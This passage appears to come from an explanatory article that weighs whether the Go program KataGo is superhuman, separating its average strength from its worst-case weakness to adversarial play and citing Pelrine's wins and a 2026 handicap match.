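Whether KataGo was superhuman depends on what kind of strength "superhuman" describes. Wang and colleagues used the word for average strength, since they estimated KataGo's level from its rating. By that standard, KataGo was superhuman even while it was losing to Pelrine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on the attack, instead concluded that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", as quoted by Marcus.

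A practical standard for calling a Go program superhuman is that no human can beat it regularly in even games, even after preparing for it. The version that Pelrine beat in 14 of 15 games did not meet this standard. A strict worst-case standard would be of little use, because any player who can lose from a winning position would fail it, including every human.

Wang and colleagues asked whether improving average play would also improve worst-case play. Go seemed a favourable case because, as Tseng and colleagues note, the programs' average play is far above human level and an attacker can choose only from the legal moves. Since strong average play did not ensure strong worst-case play even in Go, reporting the two separately is clearer than using one word for both.

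Shin's 2026 match is evidence about KataGo's average strength, because he won by protecting his territory rather than by trapping a ring. According to Son, Shin had expected three stones to give him the advantage. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Go Lives*, calls two stones a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. Since Shin still needed that help, KataGo appears to remain stronger than the best human in ordinary play.

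Human players also improve, so a program that was superhuman in 2016 might not be superhuman against the players of 2026. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if humans had not spent ten years learning from AI.
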